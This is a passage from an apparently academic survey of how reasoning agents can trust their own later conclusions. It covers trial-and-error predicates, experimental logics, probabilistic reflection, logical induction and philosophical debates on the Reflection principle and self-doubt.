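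They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. The proof therefore doesn't cover the program at the dam, which can't foresee what its successor will do. In a second version of the theory, the agent makes each choice as it arises. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red on this one too. It then ends up with $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

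To prove that this agent does not want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume that it never gets stuck in this way. If some other plan is at least as good overall as its own, the agent must judge every action in that plan to be at least as good as the action it would otherwise take. They concede that most of the result comes from this assumption, which they describe as bold and unjustifiable. The agent trusts itself because it assumes that its own decisions are good, much as the logical agent had to assume that whatever it proves is true. They go on to look for weaker assumptions under which the agent would have to reason about its later choices, and they present all their results as sketches.

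## Trusting one's own reasoning only to a degree: probabilistic reflection and logical induction

Most of the agents described so far never withdraw a conclusion. If a theory proves a falsehood, that falsehood remains a theorem, so an agent that relies on the theory needs all of its theorems to be true. People do withdraw conclusions, and they hold many of them with less than full confidence. Logicians have built formal models of both behaviors.

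### Answers that may change

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what a machine can decide if it may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer must be right, but nobody needs to be able to tell which answer is last. E. Mark Gold published the same idea as "limiting recursion" in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

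Suppose the question is whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence. The machine outputs "no" and starts listing theorems. If the sentence turns up, the output changes permanently to "yes". The final output is right for every sentence, which is possible only because this machine, unlike Turing's infallible one, never has to signal that an answer is final. While the output is "no", an observer can't tell whether a "yes" is still to come. Putnam notes that even after the machine has reached the correct answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

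In general, let f(x, t) be the machine's answer about x at time t, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A property is a trial-and-error predicate if some computable f settles on 1 for everything that has the property and on 0 for everything that lacks it.

Some questions require more changes of answer. To find out whether a program prints exactly one sentence, the machine starts with "no", switches to "yes" when the first sentence appears, and switches back if a second one does. Putnam proved that a machine with a fixed limit on the number of changes can answer exactly the questions built from "does this program ever print that?" questions using "and", "or" and "not".

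If there is no fixed limit on how often the machine may change its answer, a property is a trial-and-error predicate exactly when both the property and its absence can take the form "there is a number *a* such that, for every number *b*, …", where a machine can check the rest. Logicians now call this the Limit Lemma, which *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) credits to Shoenfield. No trial-and-error method can determine, for every program, whether it prints infinitely many sentences. For example, a machine that said "yes" at each new sentence and "no" in between would never settle if the program kept printing.

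### Theories that revise their axioms

Jeroslow (1975) applied the idea to whole theories in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*. An experimental logic is a mechanical procedure that accepts some sentences at each moment and may drop them later. *Experimental logics and Π30 theories* (1977) presents such logics as models of human reasoning by trial and error. It defines a sentence as recurring if the logic accepts it at infinitely many moments, and as stable if the logic accepts it at all but finitely many. The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable. In a convergent logic, a sentence counts as a theorem only if the logic eventually keeps it for good.

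Gödelian incompleteness also affects logics that can retract their conclusions. Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* gives Jeroslow's proof of this for any consistent, convergent logic whose theorems include Peano arithmetic and are closed under deduction. The theorems of such a logic leave out at least one truth of the form "every number has property F", where a machine can check F for any particular number.

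Keep(φ) means that the logic accepts φ at infinitely many moments. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬Keep(G).

- The logic trusts itself about G, so it keeps Keep(G)→G. If it kept G, then G would be both true and false, so it concludes ¬Keep(G), and therefore G. It now keeps G for good, which makes G false. From some moment *t* onwards it accepts G at every moment. That is a truth about all later moments, but the logic cannot keep it, because it contradicts ¬Keep(G).
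- The logic does not trust itself about G. Then it does not keep G, because anything that keeps G also keeps the weaker sentence Keep(G)→G. So G is true, and after some moment *t* the logic never accepts G again. It cannot keep this truth either, because G would follow from it.

In the first case, self-trust leads to a false belief, as it did with the knower sentence. In both cases, the logic settles on a verdict about G but cannot settle on the truth about when it did so. So Putnam's observation that we are never sure of having the final answer has a counterpart within the logic.

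Godziszewski further concludes that no trial-and-error procedure can settle correctly on everything that follows from Peano arithmetic and all the truths of the form "every number has property F". Such a procedure would be a convergent logic that misses none of these truths, which Jeroslow's theorem rules out. Godziszewski infers that a computing mind cannot learn the sentences Peano arithmetic cannot decide. This goes too far, because a machine can learn which sentences of this form are true by accepting each one until it finds a counterexample, changing its answer at most once per sentence. The machine fails only if it must also accept everything that follows from these truths (closure under deduction).

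### Sentences about one's own credences

An experimental logic either accepts a sentence at a given moment or does not. Credences allow finer distinctions, and they come close to filling the role of a truth predicate. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory of arithmetic can have such a predicate, meaning a predicate T for which T⌜φ⌝ and φ are equivalent for every sentence φ. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz replaced truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

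Their agent has a credence P(φ) in every sentence φ, including sentences about its own credences. To express these, its language contains a symbol P, so that P⌜φ⌝ stands for the agent's credence in φ. The credences obey the axioms of probability and also the following reflection scheme, for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P⌜φ⌝ < *b*) = 1.

An agent with credence 0.7 in rain is therefore certain that its credence in rain lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001. The same holds for any narrower interval around 0.7, but the agent need not be certain that its credence is exactly 0.7. The scheme also implies that if the agent gives any positive credence to the claim that P⌜φ⌝ is at least *a* and at most *b*, then the claim is true.

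This small imprecision is enough to avoid a contradiction. Let G be equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 1/2, so that G means "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2".

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By the scheme, the agent is certain that it is. But that is what G means, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. The agent is certain that it is, so it is certain that G is false. Then P(G) = 0, a contradiction.
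3. So P(G) is exactly 1/2.

The agent is then certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it gives only credence 1/2 to the claim that this credence is below 1/2. If the scheme used ≤ instead of <, the agent would have to be certain that its credence is at least 1/2. It would then be certain that G is false, and the contradiction would return.

The agent's opinion of G is still odd. The agent has credence 1/2 that P⌜G⌝ is less than 1/2, and any shortfall must be larger than 1/*n* for some number *n*. But for each particular *n*, the agent is certain that the shortfall is smaller than 1/*n*. Gorbow's system KT has a similar defect, in that every instance of a general claim can be a theorem even when the general claim is not.

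### Why such credences exist

The proof that some assignment of credences satisfies the scheme uses a fixed-point theorem. The sentence G alone illustrates the idea. Let *x* be the agent's credence in G. For an agent that knows *x*, the scheme allows only a credence of 1 in G if *x* is below 1/2, and only 0 if *x* is above 1/2. If *x* is exactly 1/2, the scheme allows any credence from 0 to 1, because the agent is certain only that *x* is very close to 1/2. On a graph, the allowed credences form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 1/2 and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the old and new credences are equal, must cross this path, and it does so at 1/2.

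The full proof does the same for all sentences at once.

1. Take any coherent assignment P, and let the symbol P in the agent's language refer to it.
2. Let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give credence 1 to every claim of the form *a* < P⌜φ⌝ < *b* that is true of P. The set is not empty, because one of its members gives credence 1 to every sentence that is true under this interpretation.
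3. If two assignments are in F(P), so is any mixture of them, because it also gives these claims credence 1.
4. Suppose that P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and that members Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on of their sets approach Q. Then Q is in F(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, so does Pₙ(φ) for every large enough *n*. Each of these Qₙ therefore gives the claim credence 1, and so does Q.
5. Under these conditions, a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P is in its own set F(P). This P satisfies the reflection scheme.

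Step 4 needs the strict inequalities. With ≤, the vertical part of the graph would disappear, and the path could jump across the diagonal without meeting it. The proof shows that suitable credences exist but gives no way to compute them.

### Knowing one's credences without trusting them

The reflection scheme ensures only that an agent is right about its own credences. It gives the agent no reason to think it is right about anything else. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.99 on a day that stays dry still satisfies the scheme, as long as she knows that her credence is about 0.99.

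The agent can even be certain of something false. Let M be equivalent to P⌜M⌝ < 1, so that M means "I am not certain of this sentence". If P(M) were below 1, the agent would be certain that P(M) < 1, and therefore certain of M, which is a contradiction. So P(M) = 1, and M is false. The scheme also does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because a parent agent has to know whether its successor's confident conclusions are likely to be true, as well as how confident they are.

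The scheme also leaves open some sentences analogous to those Löb's theorem settles. By Löb's theorem, Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is provable. Its counterpart for credences is "my credence in this sentence is above 1/2", and an agent can satisfy the scheme with either credence 1 or credence 0 in it. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to settle such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

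### Credences as prices

The agent in the reflection scheme is also logically omniscient, because it obeys the probability axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem, so the agent must be as sure of it as of 1+1=2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

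They describe a computable reasoner that starts out ignorant of such facts and revises its credences every day. On day *n* it has a credence Pₙ(φ) in each sentence φ, which they treat as a price. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy or sell a share in φ for 75 cents, and the share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process also publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

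A trader is a method for choosing each day's purchases and sales after seeing the prices. To judge how well it has done, we value its shares in every way still consistent with the published theorems. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

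A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if neither sentence is provable.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, a condition called the logical induction criterion. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The criterion weakens the requirement, used in an old argument for the probability axioms, that a rational agent never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Only a logically omniscient agent can meet that requirement, because a bookmaker who knew a theorem the agent didn't could guarantee the agent a loss.

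### How to set the prices

Prices that nobody can exploit are hard to set because traders react to the prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more profits at any price. *Logical Induction* therefore allows only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

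The algorithm has three parts.

1. A market maker looks at what a single trader would do at each possible set of prices. It raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, within the limits of $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation, at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, or $1 over all time.
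2. A budgeter alters each trader so that it cannot lose more than a fixed amount.
3. A trading firm combines these altered traders into one large trader, which exploits the market if any efficient trader does.

The market maker then sets prices so that the trading firm never gains more than $1. The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader. These prices are computable, unlike the credences in the reflection scheme.

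### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all the other properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For example, the credence in any sentence converges. If the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each time. The limiting credences also obey the probability axioms, with credence 1 in every theorem and 0 in every sentence the theory refutes.

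The reasoner can also recognise patterns long before it can verify them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run on larger inputs. The claim "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, even when it would take centuries to check. The reasoner's credence on day *n* in the claim about input *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, whether or not there is a general proof.

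The same ability gives it a limited trust in its own axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent and the reasoner learns from its theorems, then for any computable function *f* and any large enough *n*, the reasoner is nearly certain by day *n* that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most *f*(*n*) symbols. But its credence that there is no such proof of any length converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This trust would mean little if the reasoner extended it to every theory, but given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, its credence on day *n* that the *n*th theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the contradictions take a very long time to find.

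### Introspection and paradox

Logical inductors also learn about their own credences. Take any efficiently generated sequence of sentences φₙ, with limits *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ, and margins δₙ that shrink to zero. Then there are error terms εₙ, which also shrink to zero, such that on every day *n*:

- If *a*ₙ+δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ−δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") > 1−εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from *a*ₙ−δₙ to *b*ₙ+δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") < εₙ.

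These are approximate versions of positive and negative introspection. A consistent agent that obeys the provability logic GL can never believe that it lacks any particular belief. But a logical inductor can become almost certain that its credence in a sentence is low, which is what Bolander's robot needs before it asks where the striped block is.

The theorem is weaker than the reflection scheme because it allows the reasoner to be less than certain and holds only for sequences of sentences, but it treats self-referential sentences similarly. For each day *n*, let χₙ be equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.8 as *n* grows. Traders would buy χₙ if its price were clearly below 80 cents, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above, since it would then be false. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient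 trader can tell in advance which side it will be on.

They compare this to a situation in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks for your credence in the claim "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." If you become confident in the claim, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you come to doubt it, you have a reason to be confident. By 10 o'clock your credence should be so close to 80% that you can't predict whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

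Each χₙ is still either true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can find out which by calculating the price. A reasoner with credence 0.8 in χₙ is therefore off by at least 0.2. The reasoner avoids the contradiction of the knower paradox by being uncertain at the time χₙ refers to, and it can learn the answer later.

### Trust in later credences

A reasoner that expects to think for longer should expect its later credences to be better than its current ones. Let *m* be a later day that depends on *n* by some fixed rule, such as *m* = 2ⁿ, and let Eₙ be the expected value of a quantity according to the credences of day *n*. One theorem states that, for any efficiently generated sequence of sentences, the difference between the two sides of the following formula shrinks to zero:

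Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

Once it has learned the pattern, the reasoner never has credence 0.3 in a conjecture today while expecting to have credence 0.8 in it next year. This resembles Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, except that this reasoner can change its credences just by thinking.

The self-trust theorem is about what the reasoner would think now if it learned that its later credence will be high. Roughly, it is as follows:

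Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*

A logical inductor that doubts a conjecture today will still give it a credence of about 0.95 or more, conditional on its credence next year being above 0.95. This trust in its future beliefs is a probabilistic form of self-attributed accuracy, "if I come to believe φ, then φ is probably true". By Löb's theorem, an agent that was certain of every instance of the original principle, "if I believe φ, then φ is true", would believe everything.

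The theorem is false in this rough form because of self-referential sentences. Let φₙ be equivalent to Pₘ(φₙ) < 0.5. If the reasoner learned that its later credence Pₘ(φₙ) would be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that φₙ is false and give it a credence near 0.

The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a gradual weight. The weight *w* is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most *p*ₙ, 1 if it is at least slightly higher, and in between it rises steadily from 0 to 1. If [φₙ] is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, then

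Eₙ([φₙ] × *w*) ≳ *p*ₙ × Eₙ(*w*)

where ≳ means that the left side can fall short of the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(*w*) gives back the rough version, with later credences near the threshold counting only in part.

This lets the reasoner trust itself without ignoring paradoxes. If it learns that its later credence in φₙ will be exactly 0.5, its current credence in φₙ is near 0. If it learns only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, its current credence is about 0.5. It can therefore do better than its later self on a paradoxical sentence if it knows exactly what its later credence will be.

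### Errors on any particular day

These theorems all describe what happens as the number of days grows, and none implies anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices change on only finitely many days. Someone could replace the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can win only a limited amount in a million days. On any given day, a logical inductor may therefore be certain that 0 = 1, give credence 1 to two mutually exclusive sentences, or be completely wrong about its own credences.

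The reasoner may keep misjudging the latest members of a sequence of sentences that takes too long to generate, because the theorems about learning patterns cover only sequences that a program can generate efficiently. Its final credences also depend on the published theorems, so if these come from a consistent theory with a false axiom, the reasoner becomes certain of that axiom.

No computable rule can determine, for every sentence, how long to wait before relying on the credence in it. Suppose such a rule assigned to each sentence φ a day *c*(φ) by which the credence in φ is within 1/4 of its final value. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that means "on day *c*(D), the credence in D is below 1/2".

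1. D is about the result of a finite calculation, so Peano arithmetic either proves or refutes it.
2. If the credence in D on that day is below 1/2, D is provable, so its final credence is 1.
3. If the credence is 1/2 or more, Peano arithmetic refutes D, so its final credence is 0.
4. Either way, the credence on day *c*(D) is at least 1/2 away from its final value, so the rule was wrong.

The argument requires only that the credences be computable and converge to 1 for theorems and to 0 for refutable sentences. No improvement to the algorithm could therefore provide such a rule, though narrower classes of sentences can still have useful time limits.

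### Is a guarantee in the limit worth anything?

Anyone who wants to rely on such a system can correctly object that an agent has to act on a particular day, when a guarantee about the limit does not help it. A program deciding whether to open the gates of a dam, for example, needs an answer today. *Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its convergence bounds as poor. The market maker finds its prices by brute-force search, and the reasoner does not choose which questions to spend time on.

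The theorems establish that logical inductors, which are computable, can at least approximately have accurate beliefs about their own credences, trust their later selves and handle self-referential sentences without contradiction. Before 2016 one might have doubted that any computable reasoner could do all of this together. But even in the limit, logical inductors cannot become certain of every truth of the form "every number has this property" by seeing more and more examples, as one might want. No computable reasoner can do this and also have final credences that obey the probability axioms. Jeroslow's convergent logics similarly always miss some of these truths.

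A more powerful kind of predictor can have a guarantee that covers finite times. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies a predictor that forecasts a sequence of zeros and ones using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs are likely to output, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which lets it avoid contradictions.

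The proof compares the predictor with a rival whose predictions respect a model, which may give only a range for the probability of the next digit. It measures error by the logarithmic loss, which is large if the predictor gave a low probability to what happened. After any number of predictions, the predictor's expected total loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. If the constant is 10 bits, the average excess over the first million predictions is at most 0.00001 bits per prediction.

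This is stronger than a statement about the limit because it holds after any number of steps. But it bounds only the expected total, so it does not identify which predictions will be bad, and a large error can still occur late. It also applies to predicting digits, whereas a logical inductor assigns credences to arbitrary mathematical sentences. The greatest drawback is the oracle, because no ordinary computer program can answer all the questions the oracle answers.

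## The reflection principle and doubt about one's own judgement

A logical inductor learns to keep today's credence in a sentence close to the credence it expects to have later. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for people, which he called Reflection. Let P₀ be your credences now and P₁ your credences at some later time. For every claim A and every number *r*, Reflection requires that

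P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = *r*) = *r*

If you are sure that your credence in rain will be 0.8 tomorrow, it should be 0.8 today. If you think it is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4 tomorrow, it should be 0.6 today. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) describes an agent who reasons this way as treating her future self as an expert on everything.

The reflection principle is sensible advice for someone waiting for news. But it applies no matter what happens in the meantime, and it is much less sensible if you might be drugged or forget things.

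### Winning money from someone who breaks the rule

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow her credence in rain on Sunday will be 0.9. She does not fully trust her future judgement, so her present credence in rain, given that tomorrow's will be 0.9, is only 0.6. A bookmaker offers her three bets, each of which she considers fair when he offers it.

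1. Today he buys a ticket from her for 60 cents. She must pay him $1 if it rains on Sunday. They cancel the sale if her credence tomorrow is not 0.9.
2. Today they also bet 15 cents on what her credence will be. She wins if it is 0.9, and he wins if it is not.
3. Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.9, he sells her an identical ticket for 90 cents.

If her credence reaches 0.9, the two tickets cancel out and he keeps the 30-cent difference between their prices but loses 15 cents on the side bet. If it does not, he wins the side bet. She loses 15 cents in every case, whether or not it rains.

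Almost the same argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. Under this rule, someone who learns B and nothing more should adopt her earlier credences conditional on B. Many philosophers want to keep conditionalization, so the counterexamples to Reflection made them worry about betting arguments in general.

### Drugged and forgetful selves

David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it tonight, Reflection requires you to have credence 0.99 now that you can fly. William Talbott gives an example that involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on one evening in ten. Reflection then requires your current credence that there is spaghetti on your plate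 to be 0.1.

In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains when you arrive. Suppose you are now on the mountain path. Nobody will tamper with your memory, but on arrival you will have credence 1/2 that you came through the mountains, because you won't be able to rule out that your memories are fake. Reflection would therefore require you to have credence 1/2 now that you are travelling through the mountains, even though you can see them.

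Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) mentions a proposal to restrict Reflection to cases where you do not expect to lose information. This handles the spaghetti example but not the LSQ one, because the drug could leave your information intact and make you draw absurd conclusions from it.

Christensen concluded that bets made at different times don't prove that a person is irrational. They reveal a disagreement between the person's earlier and later selves, which is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. Briggs objected that people have to make plans, so their earlier and later selves should be more consistent with each other than two strangers are.

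Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both A and ¬A is incoherent, because these beliefs cannot both be true. A person who believes *that she believes* both is only doubting herself, and she may be right about that. Like someone who believes a Moore sentence, she must be wrong about something, but what she believes is not itself contradictory. According to Briggs, the bets against people who violate conditionalization expose incoherence, while the bets against people who violate Reflection expose only self-doubt. The forecaster loses money because she suspects that her credence tomorrow will be too high, and this suspicion may be justified.

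### What a trustworthy future self must be like

Briggs proves a restricted version of the principle, Qualified Reflection, for an agent who meets two conditions:

- She is certain that she will update by conditionalization.
- She is certain that whatever she learns will be true.

The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences, that she can be sure conditionalization is the right rule, and that the things she might learn form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. It then takes four steps:

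1. Because she updates correctly, her later credence in A will be *r* exactly if she learns some B for which her present credence in A, given B, is *r*.
2. Because she learns only truths, and only one of the possible pieces of evidence is true, she will learn B exactly if B is true.
3. So "my credence in A will be *r*" is equivalent to "one of these pieces of evidence is true".
4. Her present credence in A is *r* given each of these pieces of evidence, so it is also *r* given that one of them is true.

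The counterexamples violate the conditions. LSQ makes you either update badly or "learn" something false. Briggs counts the spaghetti and Shangri-La cases as failures to conditionalize, since your later credence differs from your present credence conditional on the evidence. Reflection therefore assumes that your future self is infallible in its evidence and its reasoning, but not that its credences are accurate. For example, a future self with credence 0.9 in rain can satisfy both conditions on a day that stays dry.

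Qualified Reflection still has some surprising consequences. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a great discovery. She also knows that scientists like her usually come to doubt their discoveries after three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that if she expects her future evidence to be true and her response to it to be correct, she should already doubt the discovery. This seems right, because expecting good evidence against a claim is a reason to doubt it.

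### Subtracting the expected error

Hardly anyone can be certain of meeting both conditions, so Briggs also gives a formula for people who expect to make mistakes. Let D*ᵣ* be the amount by which you expect a later credence of *r* to exceed what the true evidence will support. It is an average over the ways you might end up with credence *r*, weighted by how likely you now think each one is. The formula, which Briggs calls Distorted Reflection, is

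P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − D*ᵣ*

Suppose your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly. His report therefore supports a credence of 0.95, although yours will be 1. So your credence in heads now, given that you will later be certain of it, should be 0.95.

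With LSQ, the correction can remove the drug's whole effect. If no possible evidence could justify believing that you can fly, D is 0.99 minus your present credence, so the formula returns your present credence. Briggs also considers a version where strong evidence is barely possible, such as God announcing from the clouds that you can fly. Suppose this evidence would justify a credence of 0.99, you give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and your credence that you can fly is otherwise 0.001. If there is an even chance that you will take LSQ, learning that you will be 0.99 confident should raise your credence only to about 0.003. If the chance of taking LSQ is also 1 in 1,000, the same discovery should raise your credence to about 0.5, because the announcement and the drug are then equally good explanations of your future confidence.

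Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock defended Reflection as a description of "Rational Joe", who sometimes gives his evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, but expects these errors to balance. This makes D zero in Briggs's formula. Joe obeys Reflection without believing he is infallible, because he does not know in which direction he will be wrong.

The formula follows from the probability axioms alone, because D is defined using the agent's own present credences. Even someone who wildly underestimates the effects of a drug satisfies it, provided her credences are coherent. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which also helps people calculate one credence from others without specifying which credences to start with. The formula uses the agent's present judgement to correct her future judgement, so it doesn't help if she doubts her present judgement.

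### Doubting one's present judgement

If the later time in Reflection is the present, the principle becomes P(A, given that P(A) = *r*) = *r*. Any agent that obeys the probability axioms and knows its own credences satisfies this version. If its credence in A is 0.8, it is certain of that fact, so conditioning on it leaves the credence at 0.8.

This is a probabilistic relative of the conceit of KD45 agents, and it leaves little room for self-doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives an example that we can apply to a doctor who is more than 99% confident that her patient has an embolism. Suppose she knows how confident she is but gives 5% credence to the claim "I am more than 99% confident, and there is no embolism". She must then give at least 5% credence to there being no embolism. This leaves at most 95% for the embolism, which contradicts her confidence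 of more than 99%.

But she may have good reason for self-doubt. In one of Christensen's examples, a doctor has just made this diagnosis when someone points out to her that she has not slept for 36 hours. She should become less confident and check her work. Andy Egan and Adam Elga think that she can revise her diagnosis without ever believing that she is unreliable now, because believing that she was unreliable before is enough. According to the encyclopedia, however, a belief about her past self gives her no reason to change her present view.

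The doctor can know exactly what her credence is and still be unsure what credence would be rational on her evidence. In *Rational Reflection*, Christensen (2010) uses two examples to show when this kind of doubt should change a person's credence. Ava and Brayden both have credence 0.7 that the next US president will be a Democrat. Ava doubts that 0.7 is exactly right, but for all she knows it is as likely to be too low as too high, so she can keep it. Brayden, a Republican, learns that he often overestimates the chances of unpleasant outcomes and never underestimates them, so he should lower his credence.

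### Should a perfect reasoner doubt its own logic?

In 2007 Christensen argued that even an ideal reasoner should sometimes doubt her own logic. Suppose she proves a theorem and then learns, from a reliable source, that she has probably taken a drug that makes people accept bad proofs without noticing. She is immune and her proof is correct, but she has no good evidence that she is immune. Rereading the proof would not help, because a drugged person would also find nothing wrong with it. She should therefore be less than certain of the theorem.

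The probability axioms do not allow this, since they require credence 1 in every logical truth. She therefore cannot both respect the evidence about herself and obey the axioms. Christensen concluded that the ideals of rationality can conflict. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, thinks this kind of answer may be defensible, but notes that it makes the idea of perfect rationality inconsistent. This answer also leaves open how confident the reasoner should be.

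The argument is strongest where the stakes are high. Christensen (2010) describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airstrip 50 miles beyond her original destination. She notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet, an altitude at which a lack of oxygen could impair her reasoning even though she feels well. Relying on her calculation would be reckless, even if it is right and the altimeter is broken.

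### Correcting a credence by its track record

Sherrilyn Roush offers a rule for how far a person should lower her confidence. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, we subtract two degrees from its reading, and under her rule we can correct our own credences in the same way.

A calibration curve gives, for each level of confidence *x*, the objective probability *y* that a claim is true when the person believes it to degree *x*. Roush's rule is

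P(A, given that P(A) = *x* and that the curve gives *y* at *x*) = *y*

Suppose an eyewitness is 90% confident that the third man in a line-up is the murderer. She then learns that when witnesses in her circumstances are 90% confident, they are right only 70% of the time. Roush derives the rule as follows:

1. The witness's credence is 0.9.
2. When her credence is 0.9, the objective probability that she is right is 0.7.
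3. So the objective probability that this man is the murderer is 0.7.
4. Her credence should equal the objective probability, if she knows it. This is David Lewis's Principal Principle.
5. So her credence should be 0.7.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several advantages of this rule. It can raise a person's confidence as well as lower it, since some people are systematically underconfident. It uses the original evidence, because the witness's own reading of that evidence determines which point on the curve applies. And her self-doubt can be coherent, because her credences and the objective probabilities are different things, and she need not be certain of either her credence or her curve.

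Line 3 is the weakest step. The 70% figure is based only on the witness's confidence. If the police also found the victim's blood on the man's coat, the probability that he is guilty is not 70%, so the curve has to cover people who have all of her evidence. But the narrower the group, the less data there is about it. The encyclopedia accepts that nobody could collect enough data in a lifetime to be certain of their own curve for a particular claim.

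Roush's rule as stated also cannot help Christensen's reasoner, because the rule keeps the probability axioms. If A is a theorem, the reasoner's credence in A must be 1 given any information, including the information that its proofs are usually wrong. The rule therefore suits only doubts about matters of fact, such as who committed a murder.

### Are mistakes about rationality always irrational?

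In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends the opposite of Christensen's view. His Fixed Point Thesis is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". On his view, a person with misleading evidence can rationally believe a falsehood about the weather, but not about what rationality requires. Titelbaum limits the thesis to truths that people can know by reasoning alone, so it doesn't apply to someone who is wrong about which rule a friend has written on a napkin.

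He derives the thesis from the widely accepted premise that akrasia, holding an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it, is irrational. Suppose rationality requires you to believe A in your situation, but you believe that rationality forbids believing A. If you believe A, you are akratic, and if you don't, you lack a belief that rationality requires. Either way, your mistaken belief about rationality cannot belong to a flawless set of attitudes.

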